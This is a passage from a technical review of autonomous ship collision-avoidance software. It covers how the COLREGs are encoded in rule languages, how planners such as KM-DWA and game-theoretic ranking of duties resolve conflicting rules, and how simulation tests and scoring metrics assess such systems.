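A correct version of the first case needs an exception, so that a ship waits behind the ship ahead unless that ship agrees. SWRL handles such exceptions badly. Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues (2004) proposed the language in *SWRL* as an addition to OWL, the standard language for web ontologies. In a mailing-list message, Sandro Hawke of the standards body W3C explained that OWL's style of reasoning reflects its users' wish to merge knowledge from many sources easily. New information should therefore add conclusions without overturning old ones, and nobody should assume that a source is complete.

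For a shared layer, this has awkward results. Consider two rules:

- Rule A: if the ship ahead would have to make room, wait.
- Rule B: if the ship ahead has agreed, overtake.

When the agreement arrives, the reasoner adds "overtake" but keeps "wait", and the ship receives both. If a programmer adds the condition "and the ship ahead has not agreed" to Rule A, the reasoner can apply the rule only when the data includes a statement that the ship has not agreed. It cannot infer this from the absence of an agreement in the data, because one might exist elsewhere. Until an answer arrives, neither rule produces anything, so the ship gets no guidance while it should be waiting.

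Missing data can also pass unnoticed. As Motik, Horrocks and colleagues explain, OWL cannot express integrity constraints, which are checks that the data are complete and well formed. If the ontology states that every ship has a position and a report arrives without one, the reasoner infers that the ship has some unknown position instead of raising an error.

A further difficulty is that OWL allows one thing to have several names. Suppose the ontology allows a pilot to be aboard only one ship at a time, and two reports place the same pilot on ships with different names. Unless the data state that the ships are different, the reasoner will infer that both names refer to one ship, and the layer meant to find contradictions will not detect the conflict between the reports.

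### Closed lists, priorities and expiry times

When a list is closed, software treats anything not on it as false. Hawke gives the example of W3C's own index of technical reports, where a document that is not listed is not a W3C technical report. A shared layer can safely close the list of ships that have acknowledged its messages, because it keeps that list itself. It should never close the list of vessels in a channel, which may omit a small boat without AIS. Its record of agreements to overtake may also be incomplete, because two ships can settle the matter by whistle without the layer receiving anything. The layer can therefore report "no agreement recorded" but not "no agreement".

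Treating missing facts as false can be dangerous even in a carefully written program. Verma and colleagues' software classifies an encounter as a crossing if there is a risk of collision and the software cannot show that the encounter is overtaking or head-on. Showing that own ship is overtaking requires the other vessel's heading. Suppose that heading is missing while own ship is coming up from behind on a slower vessel off its port bow. The software classifies the encounter as a crossing and, because the other vessel is to port, gives own ship the stand-on role. But under Rule 13(c), a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must act as if it is. Verma and colleagues assume perfect sensor data, so their scenarios do not expose the problem.

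Priorities deal with exceptions more directly. Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro (2020), in *Defeasible reasoning in Description Logics*, describe defaults that hold unless a higher-priority statement overrides them, which ordinary ontology languages cannot express. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) sets out defeasible logic, which works in a similar way. Its strict rules always hold, its defeasible rules hold unless there is evidence against them, and its defeaters block a conclusion without proving the opposite. In this logic, a simplified Rule 9(e) could read:

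- r₁: the ship ahead must make room ⇒ wait
- r₂: the ship ahead has agreed ⇒ overtake
- r₃: the ship ahead has sounded five short blasts ⇒ wait
- priorities: r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂

If there is no answer, r₁ applies and the ship waits. An agreement activates r₂, which overrides r₁. If the ship ahead then signals doubt, r₃ overrides r₂. A garbled radio call could be a defeater. It would block r₂, because the agreement may have been meant for another ship, and leave r₁ in force.

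Programmers would not necessarily have to abandon SWRL. DAML (2003), an American research programme on web languages, noted alongside an early version of the SWRL proposal that suitably restricted rules could be extended with prioritised conflict handling and with conditions that treat missing facts as false. In *A non-monotonic expressiveness extension on the semantic web rule language*, Alcaraz Calero, Muñoz Ortega and colleagues later added four operators, including one for negative facts and one that checks whether a fact is missing.

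The priorities themselves can be wrong. Verma and colleagues rank Rule 18 above Rule 9, although Rule 18 opens by making an exception for Rule 9. If applied to the second Delft case, their ranking could excuse the sailing vessel from its duty not to impede a ship confined to the channel. Their program records which rules it used and which it overrode, so a reviewer could find the mistake.

Expiry times prevent old conclusions from lingering. A simple way to apply them is to rebuild the set of facts from current data every few seconds, leaving out any report that is too old, and run the reasoner again. Duties under the COLREGs, however, should end when a specific event occurs. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* lets the first encounter rule that applies block the others until a collision is no longer possible. This prevents roles from switching,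 but it may release a ship too early. As soon as an overtaking ship turns away, its projected path no longer leads to a collision, yet Rule 13(d) requires it to keep clear until it is "finally past and clear". If the layer cancelled its guidance after the turn, the ship might turn back into danger.

### What a guidance message should contain

A useful message gives the action, the reason, the rule, a deadline and the layer's confidence, and states when the guidance ends. The two Delft cases could have produced these messages, using the invented speeds and distances above:

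| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Slow to 8 knots and stay astern | Keep your course and slow to 5 knots |
| Reason | The ship ahead would have to make room and has not agreed | Your turn to port would pass 0.05 miles from a southbound ship |
| Rule | 9(e)(i) and 13 | 18(a)(iv), 8(c) and 8(e) |
| Deadline | Start within 3 minutes | Start within 45 seconds |
| Confidence | Positions high; available width unconfirmed | Third ship's position high; its route unknown |
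| Ends when | The ship ahead agrees, or both leave the channel | The sailing vessel is past and clear |

The reason should identify the belief or plan that the layer flags as wrong. The tanker pilot's radioed instruction to the frigate did not do this.

The deadline has to allow for the time a ship needs to respond. In the second case, suppose the layer is meant to keep at least a quarter of a mile between the autonomous ship and the sailing vessel. If the ship could lose speed instantly, it could wait about 1 minute and 45 seconds, but if it needs two minutes to slow from 10 knots to 5, it has to start within 45 seconds. That leaves a remote operator very little time to read and check the message, so the layer should look for such conflicts well before the last six minutes. Once the deadline has passed, the ship should discard the message and the layer should calculate a new one, because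 following the old message late may be worse than not following it at all.

A single confidence figure would not show what is uncertain. In the first Delft case, the layer could have assigned 99% confidence to both ships' positions and still been wrong about Rule 9. The message should therefore give a separate confidence value for each fact it relies on, and cite the paragraph of the rule without a percentage. It should also give the recommended heading or speed in numbers, to leave less to interpretation. Advice to "adjust slightly" could conflict with Rule 8(b), which calls for changes large enough for other ships to notice.

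Other ships may need a message too. In the second case, the paper's layer sends a message only to the autonomous ship, although the sailing vessel's captain is equally unaware of the third ship. The captain may also wonder why the autonomous ship isn't turning, since slowing is harder to see from a distance than turning. A short notice, "the cargo ship is slowing to let you cross; another ship is approaching from the north", would make the captain less likely to tack away at the wrong moment.

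## Choosing a manoeuvre when several rules apply

Advice to "give way, turn to starboard" does not specify how far a ship should turn, how quickly or for how long. The planner, the part of an autonomous ship's software that chooses its course and speed, has to decide this while still making progress along the route. Many planners express each aim as a numerical penalty and pick the movement with the lowest total. This can work well with one other ship, but it works poorly when own ship owes different duties to two ships at once.

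### From advice to accelerations

Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating situation-aware knowledge maps and dynamic window approach for safe path planning*, present a planner called KM-DWA. It joins the knowledge map to the dynamic window approach, a method from the 1990s for steering robots. The "window" contains the velocities that a vehicle can reach in the next time step, given its present motion and the limits on its acceleration. At each step, the planner works as follows:

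1. It takes the advice for the current encounter from the knowledge map.
2. It samples eight accelerations along the ship's length, eight sideways and eight in rotation, which makes 512 combinations.
3. For each combination, it predicts where own ship and the other ships will be a short time later.
4. It discards any path that touches the safety buffer around another ship.
5. It scores the remaining paths, applies the best acceleration for one time step and starts again.

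A turning ship slides sideways, unlike a two-wheeled robot, so the planner treats each short movement as an arc of a circle and shifts the centre to allow for the sideways speed.

The score is a weighted sum of six costs:

C = α·goal + β·obstacle + γ·path + δ·time + κ·stability + η·rules

| Cost | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Distance from the predicted position to the destination | α = 1 |
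| Obstacle | Shortfall from a safe distance of four hull lengths | β = 1 |
| Path | Distance from the planned route | γ = 0.2 |
| Time | Remaining distance divided by speed | δ = 0.1 |
| Stability | Square of the change in heading | κ = 0.01 |
| Rules | Departure from the action the COLREGs recommend | η = 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1 |

Song and colleagues found the first five weights by trial and error. With every weight at 1, the simulated ship kept so closely to its route and heading that it collided. They lowered the weights for path, time and stability until the ship avoided collisions, then varied η to see what effect the rules had.

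The costs are in different units, such as metres, seconds and squared radians, so these weights suit one model ship in one simulation. A large ship travels much farther and turns much more slowly. Unless the software rescaled the costs, the distance terms would grow, the rule term would shrink, and the same η would have far less effect.

The rule cost depends on own ship's role. Let ω be the rate of turn, positive to starboard. For a give-way ship in a crossing, and for either ship in a head-on encounter, the rule cost is min(0, −ω), so a starboard turn lowers the total and a port turn leaves it unchanged. A faster starboard turn lowers it further, but the formula does not test whether the ship has turned enough, so the goal and path costs have to end the turn. For a stand-on ship in a crossing, the rule cost is the sum of the changes in forward and sideways speed plus |ω|, so any manoeuvre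 raises the total. In every other case, including overtaking, the rule cost is zero.

As printed, the obstacle cost applies when the nearest obstacle is farther away than the safe distance, but it should apply when the obstacle is closer. The algorithm in Song's thesis keeps the candidate with the highest total, although the text calls for the lowest. A program that followed this algorithm would steer away from its destination, so the program that produced the results was presumably different.

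### Testing the planner in simulation

Song and colleagues tested KM-DWA on a simulated model ship in four encounters with a single vessel: overtaking, head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port. They compared it with a planner that had no collision rules.

| | Plain planner | KM-DWA |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 50% of encounters | None |
| Complied with the COLREGs | 25% | 100% |
| Route | Shorter and more direct | Longer and slower |

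The plain planner hit the other vessel in the overtaking and head-on encounters. It avoided the vessel crossing from starboard, but did so by turning to port. Only the crossing from port could therefore account for its 25%, although the paper mentions a gap in compliance there too.

The researchers repeated each encounter with four kinds of target: a power-driven vessel, a sailing vessel, a fishing vessel and one with restricted manoeuvrability. The kind of target mattered only in the crossing from port, where own ship stands on for a power-driven vessel but gives way to the others. The 16 combinations therefore amount to five distinct cases. The planner complied fully in all five, which shows that it can apply the basic rules but gives little idea of how often it would fail in varied traffic.

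The rule cost is zero in the overtaking encounter, so it cannot explain the result there. The knowledge map also restricts the accelerations that the planner samples, and this restriction may have prevented the collision. Running the planner with the restrictions but without the rule cost would have separated the two effects.

In the last test, own ship met four vessels in one voyage. KM-DWA turned early for a vessel from port, adjusted its course to pass a second, turned moderately to starboard for a third and corrected its heading to pass the fourth. Raising η from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the distances from other vessels, but raising it from 0.6 to 1 changed almost nothing. At 0.6 the rule cost probably already determined which candidate was chosen, and a higher weight cannot make the ship turn faster than its limits allow. The plain planner also avoided collisions and, according to the paper,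 followed the rules, but it passed closer to the other vessels.

Song and colleagues conclude that KM-DWA can resolve conflicts between rules, but this test did not include the hardest kind of conflict. All four targets were fishing vessels, which a power-driven ship must keep clear of whatever direction they approach from. Own ship therefore had to give way to all four and never had to stand on.

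The targets also kept to fixed movements whatever own ship did. The researchers acknowledge that they left out interaction between vessels, and Song describes the planner as reactive and short-term. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) accounts for interaction by sampling the movements of several vessels together. Its method includes penalties for a single vessel, such as for hitting a quay or turning sharply, and joint penalties for colliding with each other, failing to turn right when meeting head-on or ignoring right of way in a crossing.

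### When one ship must both hold and turn

In the two-ship example from earlier sections, own ship is heading north at 12 knots and must give way to a ship approaching from starboard, heading west at 10 knots. This section adds a third ship, heading north at 20 knots, half a nautical mile to starboard of own ship and 0.8 nautical miles astern. The third ship is overtaking, so it must keep clear of own ship, and own ship must hold its course and speed. But own ship must also keep clear of the westbound ship, normally by turning to starboard.

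If own ship could change course and speed instantly and the others held theirs, the passing distances in nautical miles would be:

| Own ship's action | From the westbound ship | From the overtaking ship | Duty broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.26 | 0.50 | Give way |
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard now | 1.7 | 0 | Stand on |
| Slow to 6 knots now | 1.9 | 0.50 | Stand on |
| Hold for 10 minutes, then turn 30 degrees to starboard | 0.95 | 0.50 | Arguably none |

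The textbook turn to avoid the westbound ship leads to a collision with the overtaking ship in five minutes. A simple system could easily make this mistake. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes one that selects the ship with the highest risk, sets half throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It would turn towards the overtaking ship whichever of the two it selected here.

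KM-DWA's formula allows for one encounter type and one role at a time. Suppose a programmer extended it by adding the rule costs for both ships. For a starboard turn at constant speed, the total would be:

−ω + |ω| = 0

Holding course also has a penalty of zero. The two duties cancel out, and no value of η can affect the choice between holding and turning. Slowing down, which is safe here, would have a higher penalty than either, because the stand-on term penalises any change of speed.

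Giving the two duties separate weights does not solve the problem. If the give-way duty has weight a and the stand-on duty has weight b, the rule cost of a starboard turn is (b − a)ω. With a = 0.51 and b = 0.49, the cost is lowest for the fastest possible turn, but swapping the values makes it lowest for holding course. Nothing in the COLREGs supports either choice. An engineer could adjust the weights until the ship handled this encounter well, but that would also change its behaviour in encounters that nobody had rechecked.

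Adding everything into one total also lets unrelated gains offset a breach of the rules. With enough weight on time, a planner will cut across another ship's bow to arrive sooner. Song and colleagues recommend setting the weight on the rules flexibly to balance safety and efficiency, but the COLREGs don't permit a ship to break a rule because it is late. The planner whose choices Jose and colleagues explained to operators has the same weakness, since it also uses a single total.

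Another limitation is that a planner that looks only a short time ahead cannot find the solution in the last row of the table, which is to wait for the overtaking ship to pass and then turn. This may satisfy both duties if a turn nine minutes before the closest approach is early enough and the overtaking ship is by then past and clear. The solution does not always exist. If the overtaking ship were making 13 knots, it would need 48 minutes to draw level, and own ship would have to deal with the westbound ship long before that.

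On its present course, the overtaking ship will pass only about 170 metres from the westbound ship, to which it must also give way. It will probably slow down or turn to starboard, and either would change the distances in the table. Own ship's best choice therefore depends on what the overtaking ship does, and vice versa.

### Ranking duties instead of weighing them

Lercher and colleagues treat such encounters as a game in the mathematical sense, where each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Their October 2026 paper replaces weights with a partial order, a ranking that may leave some items unranked against each other. For the COLREGs, they rank avoiding collisions above the duties to give way and stand on, in line with Rule 2's exception for immediate danger. They leave the two duties unranked against each other, as the COLREGs do.

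The software applies this general ranking to the ships in a particular encounter. For each pair of ships, it scores how well a plan satisfies each concern. The scores for the two duties come from temporal-logic formulas like those described earlier, with one change:

m = min(ρ, 0)

Here ρ is the formula's score, which is positive if the ship complies. Capping ρ at zero means a ship gains nothing by complying with a wide margin, but a worse breach is still penalised more. The collision score is zero if the ships stay far enough apart. Otherwise it is minus their highest relative speed while they are too close, so a faster impact scores lower.

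One plan is at least as good as another if, wherever it scores lower, it scores higher on some more important concern. In the three-ship example, holding course is better than turning at once because it avoids a collision, though it commits a lesser breach. Holding course and slowing down are not comparable, because each breaks a different duty. If the delayed turn counts as meeting both duties, it is better than all the others. These results hold no matter how much time a plan saves.

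A ship's private aims rank below all legal concerns, so they affect the choice only between plans that are equal in every legal respect. In the experiments, these aims were, in order of priority, to reach the destination and to take a short, fast path.

The software then looks for equilibria, combinations of plans in which no ship could do better by changing its own plan alone. Lercher and colleagues prove that adding private aims, or ranking duties that the law does not rank, can remove equilibria but never create new ones. A shipowner's preferences can therefore narrow the choice among lawful outcomes but cannot make an unlawful one acceptable. "Lawful" here means that each ship breaks the encoded rules as little as it can, given what the others do, and a court might judge the same manoeuvre differently.

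In an encounter between three power-driven ships, the encoded rules allowed 102 equilibria, which the ships' private aims reduced to 17. When one ship ranked giving way above standing on, 11 remained, and when another adopted the opposite ranking, 6 remained. Regulators could narrow the choice in the same way. When one of the three ships was a fishing vessel, there were 92 lawful equilibria, and ranking duties by vessel type, in the order of Rule 18, reduced these to 50. In the other 42, a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

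### Agreeing on a plan without revealing private aims

If several equilibria remain, the ships have to settle on the same one. Lercher and colleagues choose first by the least severe collisions across all ships, then by the smallest total breach of the other duties. To calculate this total, they scale the give-way and stand-on breaches and add them with equal weight. The method therefore uses weights to choose between lawful outcomes, but not in each ship's legal preferences. These weights are at least public and identical for every ship, and they cannot outweigh a collision.

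The paper offers two ways to reach agreement. In "belief play", each ship knows which paths the others could take and makes cautious assumptions about their aims. It may leave out another ship's aims but must not invent any, so the public legal ranking is always a safe starting point. Each ship calculates the equilibria under its assumptions and broadcasts the list. The combinations that appear on every list are exactly the true equilibria, because each ship has checked its own part against its real aims. The ships then apply the public criterion to these and arrive at the same plan.

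Belief play can stop early. If the ships have found a shared equilibrium by then, they use the best one found so far. If not, they can use any proposed combination of paths that is lawful, though some ship may then have a reason to deviate. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ships. The largest encounter had four ships and 164,934 combinations.

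In the alternative method, the ships pass one joint plan around. Each ship replaces its own part with its best response to the rest and forwards the result, until no ship changes its part. A ship does not need to know the others' preferences or possible paths. In four test encounters, this took about 11 to 18 messages on average, compared with 22 to 271 for belief play. But the plan may never settle, or it may settle on an inferior equilibrium. Restarting the method from up to 20 different plans found the best equilibrium in three of the four encounters and came close in the other.

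### Seven encounters and thirteen breaches

Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters between two, three or four ships, mostly travelling at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots). The ships were 175 or 305 metres long, a more realistic scale than Song's model. No ships collided in the chosen outcomes, but several duties went unmet:

| Encounter | Ships | Breaches in the chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|
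| Crossing | 2 | None |
| Crossing with a fishing vessel | 2 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 stand-on |
| Triangle with a fishing vessel | 3 | 1 stand-on |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 stand-on |
| Mixed vessel types | 4 | 3 stand-on, 2 give-way |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 1 stand-on, 1 give-way |

In the triangle, each ship has to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turn to starboard, so each gives way as required but breaks its duty to stand on. An experienced officer would probably find this sensible.

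For each breach, the software tests every other path the ship could have taken while the other ships kept to theirs. If none satisfies the rule, the breach is "unsatisfiable". If some do, but every improvement would make a more important or unranked concern worse, it is "forced". All 13 breaches were forced.

The label "forced" means less than the word suggests. A ship that breaks its stand-on duty gets this label even if the only alternative was to break a give-way duty of no higher rank. The test also changes one ship's path at a time, so it would miss a solution in which two ships changed together. It also covers only a fixed list of paths. In the triangle, each ship had 41 paths to choose from, and only two of them satisfied its stand-on duty. A longer list might contain one that satisfies both duties. Even so, the label is more useful to an investigator than a weighted total, because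 it identifies the duty the ship broke and the concern that conflicted with it.

The audit also depends on the rules being encoded correctly. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, one of the two breaches the audit reports is the overtaking ship's failure to stand on for the ship it is overtaking, a duty it never has under Rule 13. The formulas probably reclassified the encounter as a crossing when the slower ship turned, a weakness Pedersen and colleagues had pointed out in the underlying rules.

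The researchers also made one ship ignore the rules and head straight for its destination at full speed. The software identified the offender in three of four cases using only public information. In the fourth, the ship was entitled to stand on with respect to both other ships, so going straight ahead was lawful.

The method assumes that participating ships exchange messages, follow the same procedure, rank the law above their own aims and work from the same facts about the traffic. Each ship commits to a complete path before the encounter begins. In the tests with an offender, the other ships knew its whole path when they responded, whereas at sea they would discover it only as the offender sailed. Lercher and colleagues want to extend the method so that ships recalculate as the encounter develops, which will require much faster software.

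A crewed ship could not calculate and broadcast a list of equilibria, so in mixed traffic this approach is closer to a planning aid than to a complete solution. But the legal part of the game uses no private information, so a shared layer that had the ships' possible paths could work out the lawful outcomes, recommend one, and report which duty each ship would have to break and why.

### Adding shallow water

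A manoeuvre that avoids every ship can still run own ship aground. Patil and colleagues add shallow water to a planner that treats safety and the rules as fixed limits rather than weighted penalties. For each nearby ship, the planner finds the velocities that would cause a collision if the other ship held its course and speed. These form a cone, which the planner widens to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and velocity. The line described earlier, which enforces the COLREGs, runs along one edge of this cone. From the remaining velocities, the planner picks the one closest to the velocity own ship would have in open water.

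This suits the three-ship example better than a sum of costs. Slowing down and turning to starboard both take own ship behind the westbound ship, so both are on the permitted side of the line. The limit for the overtaking ship then rules out the starboard turn, which is dangerous, and leaves slowing down. But the planner does not explicitly represent the duty to stand on, so it would not hold course for another ship's benefit.

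Shallow areas have irregular outlines, which would slow the calculation, so Patil and colleagues cover each area with circles and treat these as stationary obstacles. An optimisation program selects the circles from a grid of possible centres and a list of radii. It must cover every sampled point in the shallow area while keeping down the number of circles and the amount of deep water they include. The ship can choose the circles in advance for charted waters.

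In two examples, four circles were enough to cover each area, but they also covered extra water equal to 33% and 30% of the area. A finer grid reduced this to 23% and 25%. The extra water matters little in open water. But in a channel 300 metres wide, circles that extended 100 metres from each side would leave only 100 metres, and the planner might find no route through water that ships use every day.

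The researchers simulated two encounters with randomly shaped shallow areas. Own ship travelled at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) towards a point 7 kilometres away:

| | One ship head-on | One head-on, one crossing from starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow areas | 1, covered by 3 circles | 3, covered by 8 circles |
| Time to choose the circles | 1.75 seconds | 5.48 seconds |
| Smallest distance from another ship | 552 metres | 597 metres |
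| Distance travelled | 7,840 metres | 7,818 metres |
| Longest time to choose a velocity | 4.83 milliseconds | 5.79 milliseconds |

The planner chose a new velocity ten times a second, which was more than fast enough. The detours added about 12% to the direct distance. But two simulated runs are weak evidence of reliability, and the other ships did not react. The shallow areas were also fixed, whereas on a real voyage their extent depends on the tide and the ship's draught. A ship also sits lower in the water when it moves fast in the shallows, an effect called squat, so the safe area shrinks as speed rises.

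If no velocity satisfies all the limits, the planner orders the ship to stop. The ship can only decelerate gradually, so it keeps moving for some time even though the planner has found no safe velocity. It may also drift with the wind or current towards the shallows it was avoiding. Ranked concerns would handle this better, because they identify the least bad option when every option violates at least one of them. However, Lercher and colleagues' ranking does not include grounding, and someone would have to decide where it belongs. Running gently onto mud is usually better than hitting a ferry, but the choice is less clear for a loaded tanker near rocks.

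## Testing whether manoeuvres are safe and follow the rules

A handful of simulated encounters can show that a planner works as its designers intended, but not how it copes with traffic they did not think of. A fuller test has six steps:

1. Define the operating area: the waters, traffic, weather and depths the ship will meet, and who will supervise it.
2. Choose encounters that cover the rules and the traffic of that area.
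3. Fix the measures and pass marks before the first run.
4. Run the encounters in a simulator, first with perfect sensor data and then with realistic errors.
5. Search for encounters in which the system fails.
6. Go to sea and check that the real ship behaves like the simulated one.

The description in the first step limits what the other steps can prove. A good record in open water is weak evidence of how a ship will perform in a harbour full of yachts. The draft MASS Code called this description the concept of operations and made it the basis for assessment at each step of approval, according to *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a submission from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS).

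### The Imazu and DNV encounters

In a 1987 doctoral thesis, Imazu proposed 22 encounters between own ship and one, two or three others. Researchers still use them widely, but in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023) point out two weaknesses. The positions, courses and speeds are fixed, although a small change in any of them can completely alter how a system behaves. In the encounters with several ships, all of them would also collide at the same place and moment, which is unlikely at sea.

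The same researchers, who work at DNV, propose a set of 55 combinations of five types of encounter: head-on, crossing as give-way ship, crossing as stand-on ship, overtaking, and being overtaken. Taking these one, two or three at a time, with repeats allowed, gives 5 + 15 + 35 = 55. In one combination, which resembles the three-ship problem in the previous section, own ship has to give way to a vessel 80 degrees off its starboard bow while another comes up from astern at 1.7 times its speed. The two vessels reach own ship 12 and 15 minutes after the start.

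DNV intends the set for quick "pre-screening". If a system fails any encounter, its developers have to correct the software and start a new round. The set covers only power-driven vessels in sight of one another, so it does not test the rules for fog, narrow channels or sailing vessels. Because the set is free to download, a developer could tune a system to pass it.

A free program, the Ship Traffic Generator, reduces that risk by producing any number of variants. The user chooses the types of encounter, and the program sets the bearings, speeds and meeting times. It can also add shallow areas. It discards any encounter that its classifier doesn't label as the requested type. It therefore never produces an encounter that fits none of the five definitions, although two ships are most likely to disagree about their roles when an encounter is ambiguous.

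Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, proposes the AMC Test, a broader set of 80 simulator scenarios with separate sections for open sea, restricted visibility, coastal waters and complex navigation.

### The 2026 tests at MARIN

The Dutch research institute MARIN has built a testbed for comparing collision-avoidance systems. MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept, developed over a year and a half for defence organisations in Singapore and the Netherlands. The partners chose scenarios with the help of experienced seafarers and AIS data from two areas. They scored two systems on safe navigation, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance, and examined whether the scores were specific and explainable enough to be useful. A follow-up project aims to produce a framework for certification bodies.

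In October, the software company Robosys announced that MARIN had tested its VOYAGER AI system. According to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026), MARIN ran the system through the 55 DNV scenarios and added dense traffic derived from AIS, fishing vessels, navigation near the shore, randomly generated encounters and cases written by experts.

This is a wider range of tests than most academic planners have faced. But the announcement is evidence only that the tests took place, not that the system passed them, because it reports that MARIN obtained performance scores without giving the scores, the pass marks or the number of encounters that ended badly. The headline's "validates" also goes further than the text, which describes a testbed that will be able to validate such systems "once mature".

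### Passing distance, timing and size of the turn

Most tests combine several measures, because each misses something:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum passing distance | The smallest distance between the ships during the run | A late or confusing manoeuvre that happened to end well |
| Time of first alteration | Time left until the closest approach when own ship first turns or changes speed | A turn that is early but too small |
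| Size of first alteration | Change of course or speed in that first manoeuvre | A large turn in the wrong direction |
| Course and speed deviation | Typical difference between the actual and the intended values | Whether the intended course was sensible |
| Rule compliance | Score from a formula or an expert | Whatever the formula or expert overlooks |

In the earlier two-ship example, a single 30-degree turn to starboard and six quick turns of 5 degrees would produce nearly the same passing distance. A test could detect that the six small turns broke Rule 8 only by checking the size of the first turn.

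Course and speed deviation usually takes the form of a root-mean-square error. For N moments, with actual course ψ and intended course ψ*:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (ψ − ψ*)²]

If the intended course comes from the planner, comparing the ship's track with it shows how well the autopilot followed the plan, not how far the ship departed from its original route. To measure the detour, a tester has to compare the track with that route.

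Ways to score a manoeuvre are easier to find than pass marks. Pedersen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on temporal logic that two earlier scoring systems rated encounters from 0 to 1 without defining an acceptable score. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues presented one of them in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, with the aim of establishing a "road test" for autonomous vessels. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* combines its metrics in a weighted average and leaves the threshold for safe operation to later research. Such scores can show whether a new version of the software is better than the last one, but not whether either is good enough. A ship that passes another dangerously can also get a good average if it does well on other measures.

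### Temporal-logic robustness

Robustness is the score from signal temporal logic described earlier, which is positive when a ship meets a rule. In its simplest form, for a rule that requires a minimum distance, it is:

ρ = (smallest distance − required distance) / scale

Software then limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the required distance and the scale are both 0.5 nautical miles, a ship that passes at 0.75 nautical miles scores 0.5, and one that passes at 0.4 nautical miles scores −0.2. When a rule has several conditions that must all hold, its score is the lowest of their scores, so a good result on one condition cannot make up for a breach of another.

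Pedersen and colleagues tried their formulas on an encounter in which own ship meets one vessel head-on while another crosses from port. Own ship must turn for the first and hold its course for the second. Neither of the others manoeuvres. The researchers compared two ways of handling this:

| Rule and target | Starboard turn | Full circle, then starboard turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2, crossing vessel | −0.02 | 1.00 |
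| Rule 8, head-on vessel | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rule 8, crossing vessel | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| Rule 14, head-on vessel | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Rule 17, crossing vessel | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The starboard turn takes own ship too close behind the crossing vessel. The circle delays own ship long enough to avoid this, and all its scores are positive. Its Rule 8 score is only 0.01, though, and a slightly faster target might have pushed it below zero.

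The perfect score for Rule 17 is odd, since a ship that sails in a circle isn't holding its course. The circle may have begun after the crossing vessel came within seven minutes of collision, when the formula permits a manoeuvre. Or the formula may have compared only the first and last headings, which are the same after a full circle. The paper doesn't explain which. The manoeuvre would probably have baffled an officer on the crossing vessel, and a tester should look at the track before accepting the score.

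The scores also depend on the sizes of the regions the researchers drew around the ships. They plan to adjust these sizes using AIS data, accident reports and interviews with navigators.

### Scoring a planner with its own rules

If a planner and its test use the same encoding of the COLREGs, an error in the encoding affects both. For example, if a programmer reverses the give-way and stand-on roles in a crossing, the planner will stand on when it should give way, and the test will still show full compliance. A perfect result such as KM-DWA's 100% then shows mainly that the planner follows the shared encoding.

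A separate encoding of the rules can expose the error. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) offers an automatic method that testers can apply to different planners. But separate programs can still rely on the same source. DNV's encounter generator and temporal-logic formulas both use Woerner's work to classify encounters, so a planner that also used it could share their mistakes. Testers should check where each definition came from, especially the angle at which a head-on encounter becomes a crossing. The DNV generator uses 5 degrees, and a planner with a limit of 10 degrees could lose points for a reasonable reading of Rule 14.

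Expert mariners are a more independent check, because they can object to manoeuvres that no formula covers. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, built a scoring tool by asking experts what they look for in navigation tests and turning the answers into metrics. This makes the scoring consistent, but the metrics reflect only what the experts thought when they were asked. Testers could also have several navigators judge recorded tracks without telling them which system or person steered the ship. If the navigators disagree, a precise compliance score would be misleading.

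### Adding weather and the seabed

The simulator that Patil and colleagues presented in March 2026 extends a platform from Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping. (An earlier section described its radar model.) It includes seabed data for the ports of Houston and Los Angeles. The software compares the depth at each point with the ship's draught and required clearance, and treats areas that are too shallow as obstacles. It also uses the depth to calculate the waves.

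The researchers ran one Imazu encounter in a simulated area off Los Angeles. Own ship met one vessel crossing from starboard and another head-on, all three of them 175-metre container ships travelling at about 19 knots. In the first study they kept the radar the same and changed the weather. In the second they kept the severe weather, with 100 millimetres of rain an hour, fog and 1.5-metre waves, and changed the radar:

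| Conditions | Passing distance, crossing vessel | Passing distance, head-on vessel | Heading error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weather, normal radar | 606 m | 701 m | 0.343° |
| Moderate weather, normal radar | 607 m | 784 m | 0.350° |
| Severe weather, normal radar | 610 m | 1,137 m | 0.355° |
| Severe weather, high-power radar | 606 m | 771 m | 0.347° |
| Severe weather, low-power radar | 605 m | 1,089 m | 0.412° |

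With the normal radar, own ship passed other vessels at the greatest distance in the worst weather, but only by accident, because the software was reacting to noise. In severe weather, the error in a target's speed reached about 15 metres per second, more than the ship's actual speed of 10. The collision warning switched on and off several times within the first 30 seconds, while the other vessels were still outside the zone that should have triggered it. Own ship turned early and swung up to 55 degrees off its heading, compared with 31.5 degrees in ideal weather. In heavy traffic, such a turn could have created another dangerous encounter.

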